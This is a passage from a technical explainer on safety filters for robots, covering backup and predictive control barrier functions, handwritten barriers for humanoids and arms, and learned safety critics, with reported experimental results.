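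The backup command always satisfies these constraints. If the robot carries it out, the robot does exactly what the simulation predicted, so the prediction for any moment does not change. The term in brackets is then zero, and the constraint reduces to 0 ≥ −αh(x_s), which is true for any recovery that works. The base-set constraint also holds if the engineer chose a large enough gain for it. One command thus satisfies every constraint, however many there are, and it respects the motor limits because the backup controller does. Humanoid filters that combine separately designed barrier functions often need slack because they have no such command.

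The simulation also deals with the problem of relative degree, because the cart's predicted distance from the wall half a second from now depends on the current acceleration. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for most systems under mild conditions. A computer can impose the constraint only at a finite number of moments along the recovery, so the engineer has to bound what could happen between them.

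A fixed backup controller usually recovers only part of the largest control-invariant set. Chen and colleagues compared the sets that three methods produced for a lane-keeping system with three state variables. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gave the largest set, the backup method a smaller one, and a sum-of-squares polynomial the smallest. With a more aggressive backup controller that brought the car to a stop, the backup method's set was almost identical to the Hamilton–Jacobi set.

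They also ran the filter on a quadrotor model with 16 state variables, which neither classical method could handle. Each decision took about 5 milliseconds for the simulation and 28 for the quadratic program, which is fast enough for 30 decisions a second. The quadratic program was slower than usual because it had a separate constraint for each sampled moment of the recovery.

Researchers are also trying to get larger sets from the same backup controller. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) enlarges the base set with polynomial certificates, though this brings back a method that scales poorly. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the set while the robot is running.

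### Planning a recovery or switching to one

A predictive safety filter plans a new recovery at every step instead of simulating a fixed one. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a version that uses a solver to find a sequence of N commands. The sequence must keep the robot within its constraints and bring it to a small set of states where a controller has been proven safe. Among these sequences, the solver picks the one whose first command is closest to the task controller's proposal. The robot executes that command, and the process repeats. If the solver finds no new plan, the robot completes the last one that worked.

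This avoids the problem with the half-force brake, because the solver can find full braking, but the computation is harder. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the problem is a quadratic program only when the dynamics and constraints are linear. For nonlinear dynamics it is nonconvex, so a solver may miss a plan that exists. It also has many more unknowns, since a 100-step plan for 29 motors contains 2,900 commands, while a QP filter chooses 29.

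Small model errors can also leave a predictive filter with no feasible plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem in which the robot may break constraints at a penalty. This problem always has a solution, and solving it repeatedly steers the robot back to states where the original filter works.

Model predictive shielding, which Osbert Bastani introduced, needs no optimization at run time. The computer simulates the task controller for one time step and the backup controller after that. If the simulated robot recovers, the real one carries out the task command; otherwise, the backup controller takes over. In the earlier example, the cart is at p = 0.5 and v = 0.8. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, one step of full acceleration takes it to p = 0.585 and v = 0.9. It can still stop at 0.99 from there, so the shield allows the step.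 After a second such step, the cart could not stop before 1.18, so the shield switches straight to full braking. The backup barrier function would already have replaced the first acceleration with moderate braking.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods can interfere needlessly, because they evaluate the task controller by whether a recovery is possible now or one step from now. The paper compares these methods with gatekeeper, which simulates running the task controller for many different durations before switching to the backup. If any of these trajectories is safe, the task controller may continue.

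In one simulation, a robot must cross a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps along it, moving faster than the robot can. The backup controller drives the robot to a safe pocket in the side wall. The robot followed its task controller 29% of the time with a backup barrier function and 55% with model predictive shielding, but in both cases it kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once and then continued to the goal, following the task controller 87.5% of the time. All three methods got a simulated car with eight state variables down a highway, but only gatekeeper avoided unnecessary lane changes. The percentages are averages over only five trials each, and gatekeeper still depends on the quality of the backup controller and the model.

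### Learning the backup controller

The backup approach requires finding a good backup controller instead of an invariant set. Hand-designed backup controllers are easy to analyse but often too conservative. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network as the backup controller. Their method, PS2-RL, can do this because the safety proof doesn't require the backup controller to be good. The filter simulates what the network would do from the current state, so poor training reduces performance but not safety.

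Inside the base set, a simple linear controller holds the robot near an equilibrium, such as a hover. The base set is an ellipsoid around that equilibrium:

(x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*) ≤ c

The expression on the left acts like an energy. The linear controller always reduces it when the robot is close enough to the equilibrium x*, so the robot cannot leave the ellipsoid. Yun and colleagues prove that if a linear controller can stabilize the robot at an equilibrium strictly inside the safe set and the motor limits, a suitable ellipsoid exists around that equilibrium.

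Outside the base set, the network takes over. Reinforcement learning trains it with a reward of βᴺ for reaching the base set safely in N steps, and zero if it breaks a constraint first. With β = 0.92, the value used for the simplest robot, the reward is 0.66 for arriving after 5 steps and 0.19 after 20. The network therefore learns to recover quickly, which lets it recover from more states within the time limit T.

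The researchers then freeze this backup controller and build a QP filter from it. They train the task controller with the filter on. The filter has to stay on after training, because the trained task controller crossed the safety limit in every test episode without it.

The safety theorem covers any task controller, trained or not. It assumes that the robot's model is exact and deterministic, the base set is invariant, and the robot starts in a state from which the backup controller can recover. If the filter also enforces the constraints exactly, every command stays within the motor limits and the robot is safe at every time step. Safety between time steps requires sufficiently smooth dynamics and a fast enough control rate.

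The derivation also assumes that the simulated recovery varies smoothly with the starting state. The combined backup controller switches from the network to the linear controller at the edge of the base set, and an abrupt change in the command there could violate this assumption.

### The tracking experiments

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks, each designed so that the robot cannot follow the reference path exactly without leaving the safe set. The first robot is a unicycle with three state variables: sideways position, speed and heading. Its reference path swings 2.5 metres to each side, but the robot must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre.

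The second is a quadrotor with ten state variables: three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation. It turns a full somersault while flying a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, with a ceiling at 3 metres.

They trained every method with 10 random seeds and tested each resulting controller in 1,000 episodes. An episode counts as safe only if the robot never breaks a constraint. The errors below are typical distances from the reference path, averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

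| Method | Unicycle: safe episodes | Unicycle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Self-adjusting penalty (SAC-Lagrangian) | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimization | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
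| Conventional barrier function (CBF-RL) | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

PS2-RL with a learned backup had no violations in its 20,000 test episodes, although only the theorem could rule them out. On the unicycle, it followed the path about as closely as two methods that broke the constraint in most episodes. Its speed error was 0.80 metres per second, compared with 0.43 for the version with a hand-designed backup. The reward weighted sideways position much more heavily than speed.

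The last two rows give the clearest evidence for learning the backup controller, because the two versions differ only in that controller. The learned backup cut the sideways error by about 46% and the quadrotor's position error by 56%. It could recover from 33% of the unicycle states tested, up from 23%. For the quadrotor, it could recover from 84% of a sample of states relevant to the loop, up from 60%, and from 69.3% of those near the ceiling, up from 35.5%.

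The comparisons with other kinds of filter are harder to interpret. The conventional barrier function for the quadrotor could adjust only the thrust, not the rotation, which is a severe handicap in a somersault. Model predictive shielding used a task controller trained without the constraints. The shielding method's violations on the unicycle seem to come from rapid switching between controllers at the edge of the lane.

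Yun and colleagues separately measured how much of the largest control-invariant set a learned backup can recover. They trained a new backup for the unicycle, giving it three seconds to reach the base set instead of the one second used in the tracking test. At a speed of 5 metres per second, the resulting set covered 98.18% of the grid points that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability classified as safe. This coverage is high, but it describes only one cross-section of a three-variable system, and the same comparison is impossible for systems too large for the grid method.

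### What 70 state variables would cost

The quadrotor's filter took 0.62 milliseconds per decision on one graphics card, including the simulation, the sensitivities and the quadratic program, while its control loop allows 20 milliseconds. Adding two walls to the ceiling constraint nearly tripled the number of inequalities, but the decision time rose only to 0.82 milliseconds, and the quadrotor stayed safe in every episode. The added walls required a new base set and a newly trained backup controller.

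For N simulated steps, m commands, n_S safety constraints and n_B base-set constraints, the number of inequalities is

M = (N + 1)n_S + n_B + 2m

For the quadrotor, with 100 steps and a single ceiling constraint, the count is 101 + 1 + 8 = 110. The count grows linearly with the length of the recovery and does not depend on the number of state variables, but computing the sensitivities takes time proportional to Nn³ for N steps and n state variables.

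Going from 10 state variables to 70 multiplies n³ by 343. If the whole 0.62 milliseconds grew by that factor, a decision would take about 0.2 seconds, which is much too slow for balancing a humanoid. The actual time would probably be shorter, because matrices as small as the quadrotor's leave most of a graphics card idle. A hundred steps with 70-by-70 matrices need roughly 34 million multiplications, which would take a few milliseconds on a processor that does ten billion a second. Yun and colleagues also suggest computing only the sensitivities that the constraints use, which would take time proportional to Nn²(m + 1). For 70 state variables and 29 motors, this would cut the work by a little more than half.

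The quadratic program could become the larger computational load. A humanoid's 58 joint limits alone, checked over 100 steps, give 5,917 inequalities. Each solver iteration takes work proportional to Mm² + m³, which comes to around five million multiplications, about 2,700 times as many as for the quadrotor. Constraints on balance or collisions would add more.

These estimates leave out the computation needed to simulate the humanoid and differentiate its motion at every step, but they suggest that arithmetic is not the main obstacle. A filter of this kind might need faster code or a shorter recovery, but its computation does not grow exponentially with the number of state dimensions, as a grid's does.

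### The model and the base set

A humanoid would still need a proven base set, perhaps a region around quiet standing. The theorem guarantees that a small enough ellipsoid exists but does not give its size. For their own robots, Yun and colleagues check that the ellipsoids respect the motor limits and lie inside the safe set, but they do not report how large an ellipsoid can be before the nonlinear dynamics would start to carry the robot out. Establishing that size for 70 state variables requires a proof covering every state in a region, which is the original verification problem on a smaller scale. A cautious proof could leave a tiny base set, and the backup controller would have to bring a robot in mid-stride to rest inside it within a second or two.

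The method also needs a differentiable model. A humanoid's dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot lands, slips or lifts off, and a tiny change in the current state can determine whether a simulated foot touches the ground. Yun and colleagues propose using a differentiable simulator when no explicit equations are available. The resulting constraints would be only approximate, so the filter would need extra margins. They leave this to future work, along with uncertain dynamics and tests on hardware.

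Model errors make the prediction less accurate, and they also undermine the guarantee that the backup command is always feasible, which assumes that the robot does exactly what the simulation predicts. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tightens each constraint by a margin that allows for disturbances. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also estimates unknown parameters, such as a mass, while the robot runs. The filter remains a quadratic program, but there is still no proof that it always has a solution within the motor limits.

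Yu and Fan (2026) handle disturbances differently in *LEAP-CBF*. They define the value of each state as the least total effort with which disturbances could make the robot fail while its backup controller is running. The simplest version of their filter lets the task controller act while this value is above a chosen budget, and otherwise switches to the backup. The robot is then safe against any disturbance whose total effort stays within the budget, including a short, hard shove. Because they compute the value in advance, the filter does not have to simulate a recovery at run time. However, the guarantee applies to the exact value, which they approximate with a neural network that they test but do not verify.

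This filter was tested on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which had to avoid a small flying drone. The filter used a reduced-order unicycle model in place of the robot's full dynamics. Such a filter can steer the robot away from the drone, but it cannot predict whether the robot will fall, because the model does not include the robot's legs.

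## View two: write the constraints from the robot's physics

A backup controller and a proven base set are both hard to obtain for a humanoid. The second view starts with the robot's known link lengths and masses, joint ranges and equations of motion. For example, the distance from a hand to a table is a formula in the joint angles that software can differentiate exactly. Engineers can therefore write a barrier function for each constraint by hand instead of searching a 70-dimensional state space for an invariant set. A solver then looks for one command that satisfies all the constraints, even when there are hundreds. When a new obstacle appears, engineers add another barrier function and leave the trained controller unchanged.

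Engineers can filter commands for a reduced-order model, such as a point moving across the floor, and rely on the robot's existing controller to follow the filtered command. They can also filter the joint commands directly, using equations for the whole body. In both cases, the guarantee depends on whether a plausible formula is a valid barrier function for the full robot.

### Turning a distance into a barrier function

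Joint limits, collision distances and balance all give safety functions of relative degree two. The usual remedy is a high-order barrier function, which combines a safety function with its own rate of change:

h₂ = dh/dt + αh

The command appears in the first derivative of h₂, so the filter can enforce dh₂/dt ≥ −α₂h₂. As long as h₂ stays at or above zero, dh/dt ≥ −αh, so h stays positive.

For the cart, h = 1 − p gives h₂ = α(1 − p) − v, and the constraint on the command becomes

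u ≤ αα₂(1 − p) − (α + α₂)v

The engineer doesn't have to work out a stopping distance, but the formula leaves out the motor limit. Suppose both gains are 10 and the cart accelerates fully from p = 0.5 and v = 0.8. The filter first intervenes at p = 0.77, when the cart has 0.23 metres left and needs 0.59 to stop. To keep it off the wall, the filter would have to brake at up to 4 metres per second squared, but the cart can manage only 1. The earlier barrier function, 1 − p − v²/2, avoids this problem because it includes the motor limit.

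A high-order barrier can fail even if the motors can produce unlimited force. In an example from Cohen and colleagues' tutorial, an object must stay between −1 and 1 on a track, and the engineer writes both limits as a single function, h = 1 − x². The command's effect on h₂ is proportional to x, so it is zero at the centre of the track. With both gains at 1, no command satisfies the condition there if the object is moving faster than 0.71, even though it is a metre from either end. Two separate functions, 1 − x and 1 + x, describe the same limits, but their two inequalities always leave a range of acceptable accelerations.

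### Filtering a simpler model

To keep a legged robot away from obstacles, an engineer can treat it as a point on the floor whose velocity the filter sets directly. The model has two state variables, the constraint has relative degree one, and the quadratic program has two unknowns, however many joints the robot has. A tracking controller, which may be a trained walking policy, then moves the joints to produce the filtered velocity.

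Real robots never follow a velocity command perfectly, so the filter protects the full robot only if the tracking error shrinks fast enough. The cart shows how fast that has to be. Suppose the filter limits the commanded speed to α(1 − p), and the tracking controller makes any speed error shrink in proportion to e^(−λt). Write s for the distance to the wall, s₀ for its starting value, and e₀ for the amount by which the cart is initially moving too fast. Then

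ds/dt = −αs − e₀e^(−λt)

If λ > α, the solution stays positive as long as e₀ ≤ (λ − α)s₀. If λ ≤ α, the cart eventually goes through the wall for any e₀ > 0, because the distance to the wall shrinks at least as fast as the speed error.

At p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, with α = 1, the filter commands a speed of 0.5, so the cart is 0.3 too fast. A tracking controller with λ = 2 keeps the cart off the wall, since it can tolerate an initial error of up to 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the cart hits the wall after 1.2 seconds. However, this cart can't follow the faster controller either, because it can't brake at the 1.4 initially required.

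Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models*, prove a general version of this result. They assume a function V of the full robot's state that measures tracking error. V must be at least ρ times the squared difference between the robot's actual velocity and the filtered one, and it must shrink over time:

dV/dt ≤ −λV + ι

Here ι allows for an error that never quite disappears. They then combine V with the reduced-order safety function:

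B = h − V/μ

B is never larger than h, so keeping B above zero also keeps the robot safe. A robot close to an obstacle has a small h and can afford only a small tracking error, while one far away can afford more. The engineer chooses μ. A larger value admits larger initial errors, but requires faster tracking. The filter also adds a margin of ‖∇h‖²/ε to the right-hand side of its barrier condition. The theorem holds if

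λ ≥ α + εμ/(4ρ)

When the simple model describes the robot's planar motion exactly and ι is zero, B never becomes negative. With a positive ι, h can fall as low as −ι/(αμ), so the robot may break the constraint by a limited amount.

In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly around a cylinder using an ordinary tracking controller. It stayed clear with α at 0.5 or 1, but broke the constraint with α at 2 because the filter let it approach faster than the tracking controller could correct its velocity. A second test used ARCHER, a real one-legged hopping robot. An operator steered it with a joystick towards a destination without trying to avoid the obstacles in between. With α at 0.4, the filter kept the robot clear of every obstacle throughout the run, although the robot never matched the commanded velocities exactly.

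This theorem covers the full robot, including its legs and joints, but it assumes successful tracking. If a shove makes a walking robot fall, V stops shrinking and the theorem no longer applies. Walking policies trained by reinforcement learning usually have no known formula for V. In that case, Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues suggest starting with very small values of α and ε and raising them until the robot performs well enough. This is a sensible way to tune a filter, but engineers can't check the theorem's main condition unless they can bound λ.

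### When the full robot inherits the guarantee

For some robots, engineers can avoid relying on an existing tracking controller. The tutorial by Cohen and colleagues shows how to build a barrier function for the full dynamics from a safe velocity k(q), where q lists the robot's joint positions:

h_full = h(q) − (1/2μ)(q̇ − k(q))ᵀD(q)(q̇ − k(q))

D(q) is the mass matrix, so the second term resembles the kinetic energy of the velocity error. When the actual velocity differs from the safe one, the motors can change h_full by reducing the difference. When the two velocities are equal, the motors have no immediate effect on h_full, but the safe velocity already satisfies the barrier condition. This proves that h_full is a valid barrier function for the whole robot, however many joints it has.

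The proof assumes unlimited torque and a fully actuated robot, meaning one whose motors can push in every direction it can move. An arm bolted to a bench is fully actuated, but a G1 is not. It has fewer motors than position coordinates, so its velocity error can lie in a direction that no motor controls directly. For example, when a robot tips over the edge of its foot, no motor can directly stop the rotation.

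In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models*, Molnar and Ames (2023) apply the backup method to the reduced-order model so that the filter accounts for the torque limits, and they derive conditions under which the full robot is safe despite disturbances.

Another approach uses the fact that some parts of a robot respond much faster than others. When a motor receives a new command, for instance, its electrical current usually settles well before the joint has moved far. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, write the barrier function as if the fast part settled instantly, and require the simplified system to satisfy the barrier condition with some margin. They prove that the full system is then safe if the fast part is fast enough and starts close enough to its settled value. The faster it settles,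 the larger the set of states the proof covers.

They tested this in simulation on a two-joint arm with motor currents and on the UR10e, a six-joint industrial arm. On the UR10e, the fast part was an optimization algorithm that computed the commands while the arm was already moving. The two parts may influence each other, an advantage over proofs that require a strict chain from motor to joint to position. However, the fast part must return to its settled value from a deviation of any size. This is plausible for motor currents but not for a humanoid's balance, because a large enough deviation ends in a fall.

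In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) replace the tracking proof with data. They recorded how a real G1 moved under its learned walking controller, then trained a generative model on the differences between the simple model's predictions and the robot's actual motion. The generative model gives a range of likely differences instead of a single correction. The filter works in discrete time steps and uses this range to limit the probability of a violation, so an engineer can accept a little more risk in return for better performance.

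The filter again uses a simple model of a point moving on a plane. With it, the G1 avoided obstacles indoors and outdoors using its own sensors, and the filter needed no access to the walking controller's internals. The guarantee is weaker than a proof for the full robot because it bounds a probability, and that bound depends on the accuracy of the learned model. A condition on the expected value of h also allows some bad outcomes. For example, an average of 0.1 metres could mean equal chances of 0.3 metres and −0.1 metres. Yang and colleagues collected their data from one walking controller, so a very different controller would probably need new data.

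### Filtering every joint of an arm

A model that treats the robot as a point on the floor leaves out its arms. To stop a forearm from hitting a shelf, the filter needs the geometry of the whole body. In *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, Morton and Pavone (2025) developed such a filter for robot arms, with one version for velocity commands and another for torque commands.

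They argue that the torque version is better for fast motion, because an arm with limited torque cannot always reach a safe velocity as soon as the filter commands it. In one simulation, they had an arm move its hand rapidly back and forth along a straight line that led into a forbidden region. Both versions kept the hand out, but the velocity filter made it stray from the line, while the torque filter kept it on the line up to the boundary.

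The collision constraints use a simple model made of spheres. If two spheres have centres x₁ and x₂ and radii r₁ and r₂, the safety function is

h = ‖x₁ − x₂‖ − r₁ − r₂

The robot's geometry gives each sphere's centre as a function of the joint angles. The arm in these tests, a seven-joint Franka Panda, is modelled as 21 spheres, so each new spherical obstacle adds 21 constraints. Other constraints keep the arm inside a box, away from its joint limits, and away from singular poses, in which the hand cannot move in some direction.

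A filter can satisfy its constraints and still disrupt the hand's motion if it picks the safe joint command closest to the controller's. Suppose that, in the arm's current pose, joint velocities a and b move the hand towards a wall at speed a + b and along it at speed b. The controller commands a speed of 1 in both directions, which takes a = 0 and b = 1. The hand has reached the wall, so the filter requires a + b ≤ 0. The closest joint velocities that satisfy this are a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, which halve the hand's speed along the wall. Choosing a = −1 and b = 1 instead would stop the hand moving towards the wall and keep its full speed along it.

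Morton and Pavone obtain the second result by changing what the quadratic program minimizes. Write q̇ for the filtered joint velocities and q̇₀ for the proposed ones. The matrix J converts joint velocities into the hand's velocity and rotation, and N keeps only joint motion that leaves the hand still, such as swinging the elbow. The filter minimizes

‖W₁J(q̇ − q̇₀)‖² + ‖W₂N(q̇ − q̇₀)‖²

The first term protects the motion of the hand and the second protects the arm's posture. Without the second term, the elbow could drift while the filter held the hand at a boundary. The matrices W₁ and W₂ set the terms' relative importance. The torque version does the same with accelerations.

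The filter enforced 168 constraints at once on a simulated arm, and none of the safety functions went below zero during a deliberately unsafe motion. On a small desktop computer, the torque version with the full equations of motion ran about 3,500 times a second with six constraints and 1,900 times with all 168, so the time per decision less than doubled with 28 times as many constraints. In a cluttered scene, a torque filter ran 1,000 times a second with more than 400 constraints. With 50 obstacles and over 1,000 constraints, the velocity version ran well over 100 times a second.

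These timings support the claim that a solver can handle hundreds of handwritten constraints, but they do not prove that the barriers are valid for the full arm. Morton and Pavone used high-order barriers with both gains set to 10, and added the torque limits as separate constraints. As with the cart, there is no guarantee that those limits always allow a strong enough command. Morton and Pavone acknowledge this, and had not yet tested the filter on a real arm.

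### Keeping a humanoid's feet on the ground

A standing humanoid is harder to filter than an arm on a bench because its feet must not slide or lift when the filter changes its motion. ConstrainedMimic, Morton and colleagues' filter for humanoids, therefore models the contact with the ground.

The contact matrix J_c converts the robot's velocities into foot velocities. A planted foot does not move, so J_c q̇ must be zero. Given any proposed velocities q̇₀, the filter removes the part that would move the foot:

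q̇ = N_c q̇₀, where N_c = I − J̄_c J_c

J̄_c is a generalized inverse of J_c that accounts for the robot's masses. Without this step, the filter might rely on a movement that the floor prevents.

Morton and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a dance move in which the performer leans so far forward that staying upright takes special shoes. An ordinary filter met the balance constraint in its own calculations, but the resulting motion lifted the robot's feet off the ground. When they held the feet down but left this contact out of the filter, the robot broke the constraint. When the filter used the same contact model, the constraint held. The balance constraint applies to a robot standing still. A fast-moving robot can fall even with its centre of mass above its feet, and a walking robot regularly moves its centre of mass outside the area under its supporting foot.

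ConstrainedMimic can act before or after the neural network that controls the robot. The network's input is a reference motion, usually a human's movements that software has adapted to the robot's proportions. The constraints can go into this adaptation step, or a kinematic filter can correct the finished reference. After the network, a dynamic filter corrects the motor torques.

The dynamic filter works in several steps:

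1. The network proposes a target angle for each joint.
2. The filter computes the torques that the robot's joint controllers would apply to reach those targets, taking the torque limits into account.
3. A quadratic program finds nearby torques that satisfy the barrier constraints.
4. The filter converts the new torques back into target angles, because the G1's control interface accepts those.

In the third step, "nearby" means above all that the forces under the planted feet should change little, because those forces keep the robot upright. The next priority is to limit changes to the motion of the hands, any lifted foot and the centre of mass, followed by changes to the robot's general posture.

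All the filters ran at least 1,000 decisions a second on a desktop processor, even with more than 300 constraints. They ran slower on a small onboard computer, but still well above the network's rate of 50 decisions a second. None used a graphics card.

### How many violations the humanoid filters prevented

Morton and colleagues tested the filters in simulation with two existing networks, neither of which needed retraining. TWIST2 makes a robot copy a human operator's movements, and SONIC is a motion-tracking network trained on a much larger scale.

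One test used the arm-crossing motion and the other used a karate chop towards a table. Each method had 100 trials per test, with playback speeds from half to twice normal and different constraint settings, such as the height of the table. The violation rate below is the share of frames in which the robot broke the constraint. The depth is the largest violation in a trial, averaged over the trials.

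| Filter | Network | Self-collision: frames | Self-collision: depth | Table: frames | Table: depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | TWIST2 | 37.6% | 97.4 mm | 20.6% | 424 mm |
| None | SONIC | 37.7% | 100.4 mm | 18.9% | 253 mm |
| Kinematic | TWIST2 | 8.5% | 12.1 mm | 12.6% | 100.3 mm |
| Kinematic | SONIC | 7.5% | 52.9 mm | 7.6% | 64.6 mm |
| Dynamic | TWIST2 | 0.35% | 0.50 mm | 0.28% | 0.09 mm |
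| Dynamic | SONIC | 1.24% | 0.43 mm | 3.10% | 5.98 mm |
| Both | TWIST2 | 0.02% | 0.03 mm | 0.05% | 0.02 mm |
| Both | SONIC | 0.00% | 0.00 mm | 0.29% | 0.25 mm |

The kinematic filter helps, but the network's tracking errors still leave violations several centimetres deep in three of the four cases. The size of these errors depends on the network. With this filter, the two networks violated the self-collision constraint in a similar share of frames, but SONIC's violations were more than four times as deep.

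The dynamic filter removes most of the remaining violations because it acts after the network, so no later tracking error can undo its correction. Its results vary with the network. In the table test, it left violations in 3.10% of frames with SONIC, about eleven times the rate with TWIST2, and with wide variation between trials. With both filters on, the average violation was at most a quarter of a millimetre deep in every case. An engineer could cover an error of that size by making the collision spheres slightly larger.

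The dynamic filter has an advantage in simulation because its model matches the simulated robot. A real robot has joint friction that the model leaves out, slightly different masses, noisy sensors and delays. Morton and colleagues repeated the karate chop on a real G1 with TWIST2. Although the dynamic filter alone had been the least restrictive method that kept the hand off the table in simulation, it allowed small violations on the real robot, mainly during fast motion. They conclude that a robot needs both filters. The kinematic filter keeps the reference away from the obstacle, so the dynamic filter has less to correct when its model is wrong.

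They also tested the dynamic filter only with both feet known to be on the ground. During walking, the set of planted feet changes several times a second, and the filter would have to detect each change correctly to use the right equations. The obstacles' positions were also known in advance. The table of results lists only violations, not how often the robot fell or how much of the intended motion it completed.

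None of these figures comes with a proof for the full robot. The barriers do not account for the torque limits, and the quadratic programs include slack. The filter also looks only one step ahead, so decisions such as whether to duck forwards or backwards, or when to take a step, need another method. The violation rates are good, but they measure only how well the filter worked on two motions.

### Leaving room for disturbances

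Engineers can make a handwritten barrier more tolerant of model errors and pushes by adding a margin. The reduced-order theorem uses one for tracking errors, and the same idea works for an unknown disturbance w that acts alongside the command. In the notation of the QP filter, the stronger condition is

A + Bu ≥ −αh + ‖B‖²/ε

The disturbance changes the rate of h by Bw, which lowers it by at most ‖B‖‖w‖. Whatever the size of B, the margin minus this loss is at least −ε‖w‖²/4. The real robot therefore satisfies

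dh/dt ≥ −αh − ε‖w‖²/4

If h starts positive, it cannot fall below −ε‖w‖²/(4α), where ‖w‖ is now the size of the largest disturbance. Control engineers call this property input-to-state safety. The robot may break its constraint, but only by a limited amount, which grows with the largest disturbance. For a cart with α = 1, ε = 1 and disturbances of up to 0.2 metres per second squared, the bound is one centimetre. A smaller ε tightens the bound and makes the filter more conservative.

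The margin uses up motor power. At the edge of the cart's control-invariant set, full braking only just keeps h constant, so the cart cannot brake any harder to satisfy the stronger condition. An engineer would have to design the barrier as if the brakes were weaker than they are, which forbids some speeds the cart could handle.

*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* applies this kind of barrier to a whole humanoid. In its simulations, the barrier stops the robot's hand from pushing into its torso. The approach suits small, continuous errors such as a wrong mass or unmodelled friction. A slipping foot causes a different kind of error, because the contact equations stop being true. The bound would then have to treat the missing contact force as part of w. That force can be comparable to the robot's weight, so the bound could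 be too loose to be useful.

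## View three: learn the safety function in simulation

A robot simulator already models much of what a handwritten barrier leaves out, such as feet slipping, motors running out of torque and robots falling over. On the third view, engineers should use the simulator to learn the safety function. They write down only h, such as the distance between the robot and a person, and use reinforcement learning over many simulated steps to find which states the robot can still recover from.

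The argument is strongest for humanoids. Reinforcement learning already trains walking controllers for robots with about 70 state variables, and estimating a safety value is a similar problem. A learning algorithm would account for the cart's motor limit, which the high-order barrier left out, because its training data would include simulated carts that braked too late and hit the wall. The method needs no proven base set or contact equations. Its safe set could in principle approach the largest control-invariant set, but the engineer gives up the proof of safety.

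### The safety critic

These methods usually train a safety critic, a network that estimates the safety value Q(x,u) of a command, as Li and colleagues did for small systems. If x′ is the next state, the exact critic satisfies

Q(x,u) = min{h(x), max over u′ of Q(x′,u′)}

The simulator supplies x′, so the computer needs no formula for it. The computer stores many simulated steps and adjusts the network until the two sides roughly agree. The steps can come from any controller, including an unsafe one. With 29 motors, the computer cannot try every u′, so a second network, the backup actor, learns to output the command with the highest critic value.

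The trouble with this equation is that it has many solutions. Suppose h never falls below −5. A critic that outputs −5 for every state and command satisfies the equation exactly, and a filter that used it would reject everything. Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced the usual remedy in 2019, a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

Q(x,u) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ min{h(x), max over u′ of Q(x′,u′)}

Each update now shrinks the error to at most γ times its previous size, a property called contraction. Repeated updates therefore converge to the equation's only solution. Because the equation mixes the present margin into the forecast, this solution is never lower than the true safety value and is often higher.

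For the cart at p = 0.5 and v = 1.2, which can no longer stop before the wall, the true value is −0.22. With γ = 0.9 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the discounted value is +0.03, so even a critic that solved its equation perfectly would classify this state as safe. With γ = 0.99 the value is −0.19, which has the correct sign, but training becomes less stable as γ approaches 1.

Fitting the network adds further error. A network satisfies its equation only approximately, and mostly in states that resemble its training data. The backup actor makes this worse because it searches for the command the critic rates highest, and so tends to find commands the critic overrates.

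### Removing the discount

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, obtain a contraction without discounting. They compute the safety value over a fixed period, working backwards from its end in time slices of length Δt and training a separate network for each slice. At each slice they solve

V(x,t) = min{h(x), (1 − κ)V(x,t+Δt) + κ max over u of V(x + f(x,u)Δs, t)}

In this equation, f(x,u) is the robot's full rate of change under command u, Δs is a second, independent step length, and κ = Δt/(Δt + Δs). The later slice is already known, so only the current one has to be found. Each update shrinks its error by a factor of κ, which is one half when the steps are equal. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solution converges to the true value as both steps shrink to zero.

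The proof covers the trained networks only through a bound that assumes their errors are small in every state. To push the remaining errors towards caution, the method also simulates the learned controller from each training state and keeps the lower of the two estimates.

Lee and colleagues then measured how often a state that the network classified as safe led to a failure under the network's own controller. At the best learning rate, this happened for 0.06% of such states on a vertical drone, 0.24% on a quadrotor with 13 state variables and 3.04% on a system with 40. MPC-DeepReach, an earlier neural method, had rates of 1.41%, 0.14% and 0.25%, so the newer method had a lower rate only on the vertical drone.

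However, it predicted the shape of the safe set's edge more accurately. On two-dimensional slices through the 40-variable system, the predicted edge had the wrong number of curves in 27% of cases, compared with 72% for MPC-DeepReach. An error rate averaged over the whole state space can hide such mistakes because few sampled states lie near the edge.

In the 40-variable system, which is not a robot, one "publisher" variable influences 39 "subscribers". This structure is simple enough to compute a nearly exact solution for comparison. The convergence proof assumes that the system's rate of change varies smoothly with its state, which is false when a robot's foot hits the ground.

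### Switching to a fallback policy

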